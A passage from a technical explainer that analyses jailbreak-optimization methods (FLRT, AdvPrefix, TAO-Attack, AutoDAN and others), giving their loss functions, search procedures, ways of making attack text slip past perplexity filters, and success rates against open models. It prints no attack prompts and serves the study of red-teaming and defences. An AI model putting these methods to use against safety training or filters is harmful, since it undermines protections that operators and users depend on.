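The other loss compares what happens inside the two models. At every token, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, from which the later layers compute the prediction. With h for the activations at one chosen layer, the loss is

activation loss = (1/K) × sum over i of ‖ h_victim(full prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − h_teacher(request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ‖²

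The double bars with the exponent 2 stand for the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the lists. Thompson and Sklar used layer 20 in their experiments, though they note that several layers could be combined.

The activation loss is stricter than the output loss because it compares the victim's and teacher's internal states, not just their predictions, and two different states can lead to the same next word. It may also penalize irrelevant differences. The victim's input contains the attack text and the teacher's doesn't, so some of the victim's activations presumably reflect that text whether or not the victim is going to comply.

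### The opening is still forced

FLRT combines distillation with token forcing. It forces the first F tokens of the teacher's reply, rather than a stock phrase, and applies one of the two distillation losses to the rest. F was 6 in the runs that matched output probabilities and 1 in those that matched activations. When Thompson and Sklar attacked several models at once, each model had its own teacher and its own target. For one request printed in the paper, the teachers of Llama-3 and Phi-3 both began with "Here".

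With output probabilities, the attack part of the objective is

attack loss = (1/F) × sum over the first F tokens of clamp( −log p_victim(tᵢ | full prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )
 + (1/(K − F)) × sum over the remaining tokens of clamp( XE(p_teacher, p_victim) )

FLRT adds readability terms to the attack loss and minimizes the total. Each half of the attack loss is an average over its own tokens, so a forced token usually counts for more than a later one. With 6 forced tokens and 30 later ones, each forced token would count five times as much.

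### Clamping

The clamp stops the optimizer from working on tokens that are already likely enough:

clamp(x) = max(x, −log 0.6)

If the victim gives a forced token a probability of 0.3, the token's loss is 1.20, and raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. Once the probability passes 0.6, the loss stays at −log 0.6, or about 0.51, so the optimizer gains more by working on other tokens or on readability.

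A threshold of 0.6 suits Thompson and Sklar's tests because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, and a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable. Under random sampling, the same prompt could be much less reliable, because six forced tokens with a probability of exactly 0.6 each would appear together only about 5% of the time.

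For the later tokens, the clamp applies to the cross-entropy, which can't fall below the entropy of the teacher's prediction. In the example with "The" and "A", that minimum is 0.61, above the clamp's threshold of 0.51, so the clamp never takes effect and the optimizer can keep lowering the loss until the two models' predictions match exactly. When the teacher is nearly certain of a token, the clamp works as it does for forced tokens.

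The formulas above also add a minus sign that is missing from the paper's forcing term. Minimizing the log-probability as printed would make the opening as unlikely as possible. With the clamp, the printed term would have no effect, because a log-probability is never above zero, so the maximum of it and 0.51 is always 0.51. The paper's readability term lacks the same minus sign.

### What the teacher contributes

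Thompson and Sklar report high success rates for FLRT, but these come from the complete method. Besides imitating a teacher, FLRT uses longer prompts than GCG, a search that can insert and delete tokens, and a store of earlier candidates. Neither the main text nor the appendix on settings reports a run that removes only the teacher, and the last appendix consists of example attacks.

The paper does not compare the two distillation losses either. The main success rates, for single requests and for a universal prompt, all come from the output loss. The settings table lists the activation loss only for runs that produced example prompts, and those runs also used different weights and a different number of forced tokens. The paper shows that an attack with a teacher can succeed, but it gives only an argument for why the teacher helps.

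A direct test would have to separate the effect of the teacher's target text from the effect of imitating its probabilities. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for comparing text optimization methods, can do this because it keeps one optimizer, a variant of GCG called MAC, and changes only the objective. In one version, a model altered to comply writes a 20-token target, and the optimizer tries to make the victim produce it, as usual. In another, the victim must also match that model's probabilities.

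### AdvPrefix: choosing an opening for each model

*AdvPrefix* keeps token forcing but chooses better openings. For each request, models altered to comply write candidate openings, and the victim model influences the wording so that they are ones it is likely to produce. *AdvPrefix* then uses two measurements to choose among the candidates.

- After prefilling an opening, how often does the victim go on to give a complete and genuine answer? The researchers sampled 25 continuations per opening and had a language model judge them.
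- How likely is the victim to write the opening before any optimization?

An opening's success rate and its likelihood often conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is less likely as a whole. The selection score adds 20 times the logarithm of the success rate to the log-probability of the opening. An opening that works twice as often as another can therefore be about a million (2²⁰) times less likely and get the same score. The researchers tuned the weight on separate data and used it for all models.

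The attack can aim at several openings at once:

loss = −log( p(opening 1 | prompt) + p(opening 2 | prompt) + … )

The sum is inside the logarithm, so the loss is low if any one of the openings is likely. If two openings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001, the loss is 0.22. Averaging their separate losses would give 3.57 and force the optimizer to raise the probability of the second opening, even though the model already produces the first four times out of five.

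Zhu, Amos and colleagues tested the selected openings with both GCG and AutoDAN on 50 requests from AdvBench. The table shows the success rates with a single opening when each attack generated the whole prompt from scratch, using 40 tokens for GCG and 200 for AutoDAN.

| Victim model | GCG, usual opening | GCG, selected opening | AutoDAN, usual opening | AutoDAN, selected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
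| Llama-2-7B | 42% | 73% | 26% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 80% | 5% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 51% | 20% | 36% |

The gains on Llama-3 are very large, given that the search did not change. AutoDAN's attacks on that model had failed in every way, and about a third of the replies were refusals. The new openings nearly eliminated both refusals and incomplete answers. On Llama-2 the improvement was smaller and mixed. Useless answers fell from 57% to 35%, but refusals rose from 16% to 25%. The judge that scored the final replies also helped select the openings, which could exaggerate the gains, but the researchers report that the relative improvements held with three other judges.

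AutoDAN still scores each token for readability, so better openings are compatible with readable attacks. However, these results don't include perplexities, so it is less certain whether the text stayed equally readable.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues also compare their objective with FLRT's. Token forcing is a special case of distillation in which the teacher always writes the same opening. The teacher's distribution then puts all the probability on one token at each step, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log p_victim of that token. They argue that this special case is preferable because a prompt may be unable to make the victim imitate a more varied teacher, which would keep the loss high. A varied teacher might also require many sample replies instead of one.

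These are reasonable concerns, but FLRT's high success rates suggest that the method works despite them. The comparison also leaves out one of FLRT's advantages, which is that its loss covers text after the opening. AdvPrefix chooses openings that usually lead to compliance, but then relies on the victim model to continue. The two methods have not been tested against each other under the same conditions. Still, the jump on Llama-3 suggests that part of FLRT's success could come simply from a better opening, which the teacher also provides.

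### Attacks without a fixed target

AdvPrefix selects its openings before the attack begins. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) argues that a fixed pool of openings can't guarantee an answer that is harmful, relevant, or even possible to elicit from the victim. Instead, it samples candidate targets from the victim's own replies in every round and picks one by scoring qualities such as harmfulness and relevance.

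*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the target text from the objective. The attack maximizes the probability that the victim's reply is unsafe, as estimated by a separate classifier. Because the reply is made of discrete tokens, no gradient passes from the classifier back to the prompt. The attack works around this by alternating between two steps.

1. Take the victim's current reply in numerical form, z, and adjust it to minimize −log S(z) + λ × (1 − similarity to the current reply). S(z) is the classifier's probability that the reply is unsafe, and the second term keeps z close to something the victim might write.
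2. Adjust the suffix to reduce the squared distance between the victim's output and the adjusted reply.

The second step resembles FLRT in that it also pulls the victim's output towards a set of numbers, but these come from the classifier's gradient instead of a teacher. The classifier and the victim may tokenize text differently, so the attack has to translate the adjustment from one vocabulary to the other. The suffix is also numerical during the search, and the attack converts it to text by taking the top token at each position.

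Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two steps in order also solves the original problem, but only if prompts and replies can vary continuously and each step finds its exact optimum. In practice, the attack has to turn the suffix into real tokens, so the proof explains the design but doesn't guarantee the result.

With 100 iterations per request on AdvBench, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time on average over five models and two judges. The paper's claimed lead of more than 40 percentage points comes from a comparison that also limited the other attacks to 100 iterations. GCG tried 16 candidates per iteration, or 1,600 in total, compared with 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' original experiments. When the other attacks ran with their default settings, AdvPrefix came second with 73.8%. Even with those settings, GCG and AdvPrefix stopped as soon as a reply contained no stock refusal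 phrase, which may have ended some runs before the reply was harmful.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. One of the two judges was GPTFuzzer, the classifier that guided the attack. The other was not used in the optimization and gave similar results, so the attack was not merely exploiting GPTFuzzer's errors. But on Llama-3, where the success rates with these two judges were 95% and 97%, the rates were lower with three general-purpose models: 82% with GPT-4o, 64% with Claude and 56% with Gemini. The attack still had a higher success rate than all the others with each of these judges, though its lead over PAIR was only four points with GPT-4o.

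The loss has no readability term, and its similarity term applies to the reply, not the suffix. Even so, a perplexity filter didn't reduce the method's success rate on Llama-3, while GCG's fell from 24% to 5%. The printed suffixes consist mostly of ordinary words in broken sentences. This may be due to their starting text, which depends on the request and the victim model, but Huang and colleagues don't test that.

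### TAO-Attack: penalizing the refusal

FLRT gives the victim an example of what to write after the opening. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, keep the usual kind of target response and specify what the victim should avoid. They first collect a few refusals from the victim and use one at a time in the loss:

stage-one loss = −log p(target | prompt) + α × log p(refusal | prompt, target)

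The second term rewards prompts that make the refusal unlikely after the opening, so it addresses the reversal directly. Once the reply begins with the target, the attack switches to

stage-two loss = −log p(target | prompt) + β × log p(current continuation | prompt, opening)

This pushes the victim model away from its current continuation of the opening, in the hope that another continuation will be more harmful. If refusals appear in three consecutive steps, the attack returns to stage one. Both α and β are 0.2.

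Neither penalty has a limit like FLRT's clamp. At α = 0.2, making a refusal ten times less likely lowers the loss by 0.46, even if its probability was already negligible. Avoiding one refusal doesn't rule out others, so stage one rotates through several.

*TAO-Attack* reports a 92% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a fixed starting suffix, compared with 68% for I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG. A reply counted as a success only if an automated refusal-phrase check, GPT-4 Turbo and human reviewers all agreed. The attack also changes how GCG shortlists tokens. It first favours tokens whose embeddings lie in the direction of the gradient, then considers how far away they are.

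The ablation is less clear about the two-stage loss. Adding stage one appears to raise success from 65% to 100%, but that comparison also changes the target. The weaker version used I-GCG's style of target, in which the model declares its own output harmful, and the stronger version did not. Another experiment put that declaration back into the complete attack:

| | Target with the declaration | Target without it |
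|---|---|---|
| New shortlist only | 65% | not reported |
| New shortlist and two-stage loss | 65% | 100% |

With the declaration, the success rate was 100% with or without stage two of the loss, but stage two reduced the average number of iterations from 261 to 243. The missing result would show whether a plain target alone was enough to reach 100%. If so, the main lesson would again be that the wording of the target matters.

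*TAO-Attack* doesn't try to keep the suffix readable. It optimizes 20 tokens with no perplexity term, and the defences it tests don't include a perplexity filter. Its loss could in principle replace the attack objective in AutoDAN or FLRT, but the search would then have to make the target likely and the refusals unlikely while choosing from far fewer words, because the prompt must stay readable.

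## How the student-teacher attack edits its text and keeps it readable

FLRT can delete, insert or replace single tokens anywhere in its text at any time, whereas AutoDAN can't revise a word once it has moved on to the next one. FLRT's text can stand before the request, after it, or on both sides. As Thompson and Sklar describe it, FLRT doesn't use a gradient to propose new tokens.

### One iteration

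FLRT keeps a buffer of the best prompts it has found. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Take the prompt with the lowest loss out of the buffer.
2. Make 16 new versions of it. Each has one random edit, which deletes, inserts or swaps a token at a random position, or appends a token at the end.
3. Compute the full loss of every version.
4. Put the best versions in the buffer.

The full loss is

total loss = attack loss + average over the scoring models of ( C_XE × log perplexity + C_rep × repetition penalty )

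The attack loss covers both the forced opening and the imitation of the teacher. The scoring models are language models that measure how readable the prompt is, and C_XE and C_rep weight fluency and repetition, respectively. The perplexity covers the whole user message, including the request, so the attack text has to fit the request as well as read well by itself.

The mix of edits changes during a run. These are the probabilities for the two main experiments, one of which attacked single requests while the other looked for a universal prompt:

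| Experiment | Iterations | Delete | Insert | Swap | Append |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | First 150 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single requests | 150 to 1,300 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Single requests | Last 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Universal prompt | First 500 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Universal prompt | After 500 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Both schedules start by favouring edits that make the text longer, then treat all edits inside the text equally. Thompson and Sklar don't recommend the first schedule, since simple schedules, or none at all, seemed to work just as well. In the universal run, they also kept the prompt between 200 and 250 tokens by switching off deletions below that range and insertions above it.

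FLRT tests 16 candidates per iteration, far fewer than the 512 of GCG and AutoDAN. A larger batch would use the GPU more efficiently, but Thompson and Sklar found that two iterations with fewer candidates often lower the loss faster than one with more, especially early in a run. An attack on a single request took 1,400 iterations, or 22,400 candidates. That is less than a tenth of GCG's 256,000, but each candidate takes more compute to evaluate because FLRT's prompts are much longer.

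### Drawing new tokens from a language model

To insert or swap a token, FLRT has a language model predict the next token from the text before that position. It draws 64 different tokens (32 in some runs) according to the predicted probabilities, then picks one of them uniformly at random. When it attacks several models at once, it randomly chooses one of those models in each iteration to make the predictions. The idea of drawing tokens from a model's predictions comes from BEAST, which uses the victim model's predictions but adds tokens only at the end of the text.

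The second draw makes the proposals much more varied than ordinary sampling. If the model gives "ing" a probability of 0.97 after "by inject", "ing" will almost certainly be among the 64 tokens, but FLRT then picks it only one time in 64. Most proposals at such a position will read badly, and FLRT has to use the loss to reject them. Where many continuations would be natural, the second draw lets FLRT try dozens of plausible words instead of repeating the same few.

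The prediction also ignores the text after the position. In "in four short lines", the model might propose "one" in place of "four", and the mismatch with "lines" shows up only when FLRT computes the perplexity of the complete prompt. GCG-reg has the same problem, but FLRT can often work around it by inserting and deleting tokens. "In short lines", "in four short lines" and "in four very short lines" all read well, and each is one edit away from the next. A fixed-length search could not move between them without changing other words too.

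### Searching without a gradient

The settings in FLRT's appendix match this description. They include the number of proposed tokens, the probability of each edit, the loss weights and the length limits, but no setting for a gradient-based shortlist, such as the number of top-ranked tokens that GCG and AutoDAN require. The paper mentions gradient rankings only when it explains the earlier attacks. FLRT still requires access to the victim's weights, because the teacher is an altered copy of the victim.

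AutoDAN seems to need its gradient, since the attack almost never succeeded when Zhu and colleagues left the gradient out of preliminary selection. FLRT may work without one because it can return to a position hundreds of iterations later, whereas AutoDAN takes about four steps per token. This is a guess, because Thompson and Sklar did not run FLRT with a gradient.

Other work suggests that the gradient is useful but noisy. Cardoso and colleagues tested it while searching for text that activates a chosen feature of the model Gemma 2 2B. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs and made 64 new versions of each with gradient-ranked tokens and 64 with tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Among the gradient-ranked tokens, a high rank hardly made an improvement more likely, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. Many of the sampled tokens that helped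 had poor gradient ranks, so a search that used only the gradient would have missed them. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. When Cardoso and colleagues added FLRT's edits to their version of EPO, they used both sources and made half of the edits gradient-based swaps.

### The buffer

GCG continues from the best candidate of each batch even if the whole batch is worse than the previous prompt. Thompson and Sklar avoid this with a buffer they took from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024).

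Suppose that FLRT explores a prompt with a loss of 1.00 and the best of the 16 new versions has a loss of 1.10. GCG would continue from that version. If FLRT's buffer holds a prompt with a loss of 1.02 from an earlier iteration, FLRT continues from that prompt instead. Thompson and Sklar report that the buffer prevents the increases in loss that they saw without it. The loss in this example still rises slightly, from 1.00 to 1.02, because FLRT removes each prompt from the buffer before exploring it. Removing prompts also stops the search from spending every iteration on the same one.

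The buffer was originally used to save money. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid API, where they had to reconstruct the probability of the target text one token at a time. They could discard a candidate as soon as its partial loss exceeded the loss of the worst prompt in the buffer, without paying for the remaining tokens, which cut the cost by about 30%. Their buffer held 128 prompts, but FLRT's settings don't include a buffer size.

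Hayase and colleagues also tried dropping the gradient, which they call "a rather weak signal" in GCG. They warn that the extra evaluations this requires can take too much compute. To limit this, they tried one replacement at every position, found the position where it helped most, and tested further tokens only there. FLRT instead chooses positions at random.

### Longer prompts

Thompson and Sklar tested the effect of length by starting the search from prompts of different lengths and allowing each to grow or shrink by at most 10%. They ran each search until the loss stopped falling and averaged five runs per length. Longer prompts reached a lower combined loss.

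This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that GCG with a perplexity penalty did worse with 20 tokens than with 10. They used the same number of evaluations for every length, while Thompson and Sklar ran their attack until the loss leveled off.

Thompson and Sklar interpret the lower loss as a sign of a stronger attack, but the combined loss also includes the readability terms. Average perplexity tends to fall as a text gets longer, because the model has more context for predicting each new token. Each improbable token also has less effect on the average in a longer prompt. With a fluency weight of 0.2, a swap to gibberish that lowers the log-probability by 12.4, as in the GCG-reg example, adds 0.12 to the loss of a 20-token prompt but only 0.01 to the loss of a 225-token prompt. Part of the benefit of length may therefore come from a smaller readability penalty, and the result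 doesn't separate this effect from any gain in attack strength.

Longer prompts also slow the search. In the universal run, each iteration took 5 to 13 seconds, depending on the prompt's length. The full run of up to 5,000 iterations took 15 hours, although the loss had mostly levelled off after three hours. Thompson and Sklar would like to optimize prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and they suggest this might require changing several tokens per iteration.

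### How a search exploits perplexity

Perplexity is only a proxy for readability, so a search that optimizes it hard enough finds text that scores well but isn't readable. Thompson and Sklar give an example prompt that has a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but that no person would take for normal writing. It illustrates two ways to lower perplexity without making text more readable.

Repetition is one way to lower perplexity without making the text more readable. In some GCG prompts, the repetition was a row of exclamation marks left over from the starting text. FLRT's search produces repetition itself because repetition lowers the loss. Suppose a 20-token prompt has a perplexity of 100 and the search adds 20 copies of one token, each with a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 10.5, though the original 20 tokens are no more readable than before.

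The other is nonsense to which the victim model assigns a high probability. A language model learns its probabilities from ordinary text, and they can be badly wrong for strings unlike its training data. Few random strings get a wrongly high probability, but FLRT compares thousands of candidates and keeps those with low scores, so it tends to find them. The usual setup makes this worse because the victim model both proposes the new tokens and scores the result.

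To keep prompts readable, Thompson and Sklar changed the loss by averaging the perplexity over several models and penalizing repeated tokens. They used both changes for the universal prompt but not for their main results on single requests. People or a capable language model could judge readability directly, but Thompson and Sklar considered both options too expensive for a search that scores so many prompts.

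### Scoring with several models

FLRT averages the log perplexity over two or three models. A string that exploits one model's errors will often be improbable under another. If a nonsense string has a perplexity of 17.6 under one model and 1,000 under a second, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a perplexity of 133. The string therefore scores worse than a readable prompt with a perplexity of 40 under both models, although it would have scored better under the first model alone.

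Thompson and Sklar used all three victim models as scoring models for the universal prompt. In further attacks on Llama-2, they added Phi-3 and Pythia-410M, a small model that takes little compute to run. Small models may not be the best choice for scoring fluency, however. In their earlier work on EPO, Thompson and colleagues found that scoring fluency with larger models produced text that people understood better, but took more compute.

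Averaging makes such exploits less likely but can't rule them out. Repetition is the clearest exception, because language models generally learn to predict that a repeated token will keep repeating. All the scoring models would give repetitive text a good score, so FLRT needs a separate term for repetition.

### The repetition penalty

The penalty counts how often each token occurs in the prompt:

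repetition penalty = (1/M) × sum over the distinct tokens of (number of occurrences − 1)^1.5

M is the length of the prompt in tokens. A token adds nothing to the sum if it occurs once, 1^1.5 = 1 if it occurs twice, 3^1.5 = 5.2 if it occurs four times, and 9^1.5 = 27 if it occurs ten times. Because the exponent is greater than 1, each further repetition adds more than the one before. Models can split the same text into different tokens, so FLRT computes the penalty with each scoring model's tokenizer and averages the results.

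The weight C_rep has to be large enough that repeating a token doesn't pay. Suppose that a swap replaces a token with a copy of another token that so far occurs only once. If the copy is easier to predict, the total log-probability of the prompt rises by some amount ΔX. The log perplexity is an average over M tokens, so the fluency part of the loss falls by C_XE × ΔX / M. The sum in the repetition penalty rises from 0 to 1, which adds C_rep / M to the loss. The swap brings no advantage if

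C_rep / M ≥ C_XE × ΔX / M

M cancels, which leaves C_rep ≥ C_XE × ΔX. Thompson and Sklar typically set ΔX to 1.8, so C_rep is 1.8 times C_XE. The derivation explains why the two weights should be proportional, but it doesn't determine the value 1.8. With that value, a first repetition lowers the sum of the two weighted terms only if the repeated token is more than e^1.8, or about 6, times as probable as the token it replaces.

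Further repetitions have to meet a higher threshold. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each one, assuming that the swap doesn't affect the other tokens' probabilities or the attack loss.

| Occurrences of the token | Contribution to the sum | Added by the last occurrence | How many times more probable the copy must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 27 |
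| 4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 71 |
| 10 | 27 | 4.4 | 2,600 |

In a text with a perplexity of 50, a typical token has a probability of about 1/50, so replacing it with a copy that the model predicts with certainty makes the token only 50 times as probable. That gain would outweigh the penalty for a third occurrence but not for a fourth. The penalty therefore stops the search from filling the prompt with dozens of copies, unless the copies also help the attack.

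Three of the appendix experiments use exactly the 1.8 ratio. The universal run was stricter, with a repetition weight of 0.5 and a fluency weight of 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. At that ratio, a first repetition has to be about 12 times as probable.

Thompson and Sklar admit that the penalty is too harsh for common words such as "the" and "a". It treats ten uses of "the" spread over several sentences the same as ten copies of a rare word in a row. The problem gets worse with length. If every twentieth token is "the", a 100-token prompt contains it five times, which adds 8/100 = 0.08 to the penalty. A 200-token prompt contains it ten times, which adds 27/200 = 0.135, although the writing is no more repetitive. The search can therefore lower the penalty by leaving out articles that a person would write. Thompson and Sklar suggest correcting for how common each token normally is, but they did not implement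 this.

They also don't measure how much either countermeasure improves readability. Their evidence is a set of example prompts, without human ratings. In Cardoso and colleagues' work on model features, three raters judged prompts for 60 features and found those from GCG with a fluency penalty no easier to interpret than those from GCG without one. The raters judged whether a prompt revealed what its feature responds to, not whether it read like normal writing, but the result is another reason not to assume that lower perplexity makes text more meaningful to people.

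### The starting text

When FLRT starts from a long string of random tokens, it can produce text that mixes languages. One example in the paper has passages in English, French and Japanese, with words from several other languages in between. Thompson and Sklar compare the process to crystallization, in which separate crystals form in a liquid and grow until they meet.

The fluency term causes this mix of languages because it works locally. A token's probability depends heavily on the words just before it, so a French word becomes more likely next to other French words. If a few French tokens are close together by chance in the random string, the search improves the loss by making their neighbours French too, while an English patch grows elsewhere. Once the patches meet, translating one would take many edits, and the first would make the text less fluent by putting a single English word in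 a French sentence.

The borders between patches raise perplexity only slightly. If a 200-token prompt has four borders, and each lowers the total log-probability by 8, the average per token falls by 4 × 8 / 200 = 0.16, which raises a perplexity of 40 to only 47. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag that increase, and Thompson and Sklar consider such text acceptable if low perplexity is the attacker's only goal. They report that patches can also differ in subject, so a prompt in one language may still jump between unrelated topics.

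They avoid the problem by starting from an empty string, a very short one, or text that is already coherent. With an empty start, the attack text has no separate patches to grow towards each other. The model predicts the first tokens from the request and later ones from the text already there, so the prompt tends to stay in one language. A human-written start is already in one language, and the search then edits it piece by piece.

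Thompson and Sklar tried starting from several such texts, including a known role-play jailbreak, a scene from *Hamlet*, a passage of Spanish prose and a short sorting program. A coherent start helped preserve the text's overall form. After optimization, the role-play prompt was still in English and kept its main character, but many of its sentences no longer made sense. GCG's usual row of exclamation marks worked poorly as a start in FLRT, probably because the first edits raise its very low perplexity, as they do in GCG-reg.

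The starting text can also affect how well the search meets its main objective. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG from a model-written prompt and from one made of random tokens. The model-written prompt led to stronger activation in 62% of cases. This probably overstates the general advantage of model-written text, because they had picked the two prompts as the best and worst of six in an earlier experiment. Results also varied considerably between runs from the same prompt, so they depend partly on chance.

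Hayase and colleagues found a much larger effect for a different goal, making GPT-3.5 Turbo output an exact string. They filled the starting prompt with copies of that string, and for 28% of the strings the model produced the exact output before the search began. An attacker who wants readable text can't use this method, because the prompt is almost entirely repetition.

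## Success rates on the model under attack

Zhu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 88% for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B. Thompson and Sklar measured 96% for FLRT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a much harder target. The two figures are not comparable, because AutoDAN's is for universal suffixes tested on requests not used in the optimization, while FLRT's is for prompts optimized for each request. The two teams also used different judges and measured perplexity differently.

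### AutoDAN with and without a perplexity filter

In AutoDAN's main test, Zhu and colleagues optimized universal suffixes on the first 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on the next 25. They sampled the victim models' replies at a temperature of 1 and counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a stock refusal phrase.

The filter used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of the suffix, given the request, and blocked any prompt that scored above 884. Zhu and colleagues set this threshold so that the filter would wrongly flag 10% of a sample of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They suggest that an operator could send flagged prompts to a human reviewer instead of blocking them.

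| Victim | Method | Test success, no filter | Test success, with filter | Mean suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Request alone | 4.0% | 4.0% | – |
| | GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| | GCG-reg | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| | AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | Request alone | 28.0% | 28.0% | – |
| | GCG | 96.0% | 0% | 615,979 |
| | GCG-reg | 87.2% | 69.6% | 287 |
| | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 89.3% | 42 |
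| Pythia-12B | Request alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | – |
| | GCG | 100% | 0% | 8,603 |
| | GCG-reg | 94.0% | 78.7% | 484 |
| | AutoDAN | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63 |

Without a filter, GCG has the highest success rate on all three models. The filter stops every GCG attack but no AutoDAN attacks. On Vicuna-7B, GCG-reg and AutoDAN are about equally successful before filtering, so AutoDAN's advantage over GCG-reg on that model comes entirely from getting past the filter.

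The results on Pythia-12B are weak evidence of how well any of the attacks work, because the model complied with 84% of the requests without an attack. AutoDAN could add at most 16 percentage points and added 11.5. GCG-reg with the filter did worse than no attack. If a suffix never turns compliance into a refusal, AutoDAN overcame 88% of the refusals on Vicuna-7B, 85% on Guanaco-7B and 72% on Pythia-12B.

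The perplexity of 12 on Vicuna-7B probably makes AutoDAN's text look more natural than it is. AutoDAN chose words to which Vicuna-7B assigned high probability, and the perplexity was then measured with Vicuna-13B, a larger model from the same family. Text that exploits Vicuna-7B's errors is likely to exploit some of Vicuna-13B's too. The higher values for Guanaco-7B and Pythia-12B fit this explanation, although those target models also differ from Vicuna in other ways. A filter that used an unrelated model might give higher values for the same suffixes, but they would have to be about 70 times as high to reach 884.

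Zhu and colleagues conclude that no perplexity filter can defend against AutoDAN. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeds 88% of the time, and a filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push that below 60%. Their conclusion holds for filters that flag improbable text, but the same figures suggest that AutoDAN's text is unusually predictable. About two thirds of its successful attacks would pass a filter that flags 90% of ordinary prompts, so they must have a lower perplexity than those prompts. A filter that flagged text for being too predictable might catch these attacks while flagging only 10% of ordinary prompts.

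Zhu and colleagues did not test such a filter. It would probably do worse in practice because it would have to score the whole message without knowing where the suffix began. An attacker could also respond by raising the weight w₂ to make the text less predictable.

The paper reports averages over five runs, but some may come from a different number of runs. Five runs on 25 requests give 125 replies, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.8%. AutoDAN's 88.0% is, but GCG-reg's 86.9% and 21.1% are not. Seven runs would match GCG-reg's figures on Vicuna-7B, and nine would match AutoDAN's training and test rates. Extra runs reduce the effect of luck in the search, but every run used the same 25 test requests, which are a small sample of what people might ask.

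Zhu and colleagues also optimized suffixes on one request at a time. AutoDAN succeeded on that request in every run, on all three models, and every suffix passed the filter. GCG-reg also succeeded in every run before filtering, but the filter reduced its success rate to 60% on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

### How far to trust the judges

Searching for refusal phrases counts any reply without one as a success, even if it is off-topic or useless. To find out how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand. They generated 20 universal suffixes on Vicuna-7B, kept the ten with the lowest loss on the training requests, and combined each with 20 new requests. They sent these 200 prompts to Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

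Two of the researchers labelled every reply. To count as a success, a reply had to engage with the request, stay on topic and contain harmful content. The two gave half a point to replies they disagreed about or found ambiguous. Of the 600 replies, 48 were hard to judge, such as answers too vague to act on and instructions that only an expert could check.

These are the results for the 200 replies from Vicuna-7B:

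| Judge | Success rate | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4, asked only whether the reply is harmful | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4, shown the request and a worked example | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Small classifier trained to detect harmful text | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Human labels | 85.8% | – |

The phrase search overstated the success rate by 11 points. If the same proportion of apparent successes were false in the main test, AutoDAN's 88% on Vicuna-7B would fall to about 78%. This correction is rough, because the check used the best ten suffixes and slightly different settings. The check also covered only replies to AutoDAN, so GCG's rates might need a larger or smaller correction.

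A judge that called every reply a success would have agreed with the human labels about 86% of the time, slightly more often than either the phrase search or the better GPT-4 judge. The agreement figures are therefore weaker support than they appear to be for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the phrase search is a cheap and reasonable substitute for human judgment. The GPT-4 judge got the overall success rate nearly right because its false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out.

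The phrase search overstates the success rate by a larger proportion when few attacks succeed. It gave a rate of 73.0% on GPT-3.5, compared with 56.8% from the human labels, and 23.5% on GPT-4, compared with 10.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more capable models often seem to go along with a request and then steer towards a harmless answer, which a search for refusals at the start of the reply would miss.

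The prompt given to a judge model can matter as much as the choice of model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports a test in which Llama-3-70B judged the same 2,000 replies with two different prompts. The researchers had first labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. With a prompt from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the judge missed 42% of the successful attacks and counted 3% of the failed ones as successes. With the researchers' own prompt, which listed categories of harm, it missed 6% and counted 10% of the failed ones as successes. If half of all attacks really succeeded, the first prompt would give a success rate of about 30% and the second about 52%.

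### FLRT on single requests

Thompson and Sklar optimized a separate prompt for each of the 520 AdvBench requests and counted a success when GPT-4o judged that the victim model had complied. They used the victim model to compute the perplexity of the whole user message, including the request.

| Victim | Success rate | Requests answered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 517 | 13 |
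| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 499 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 486 | 33 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 496 | 287 |

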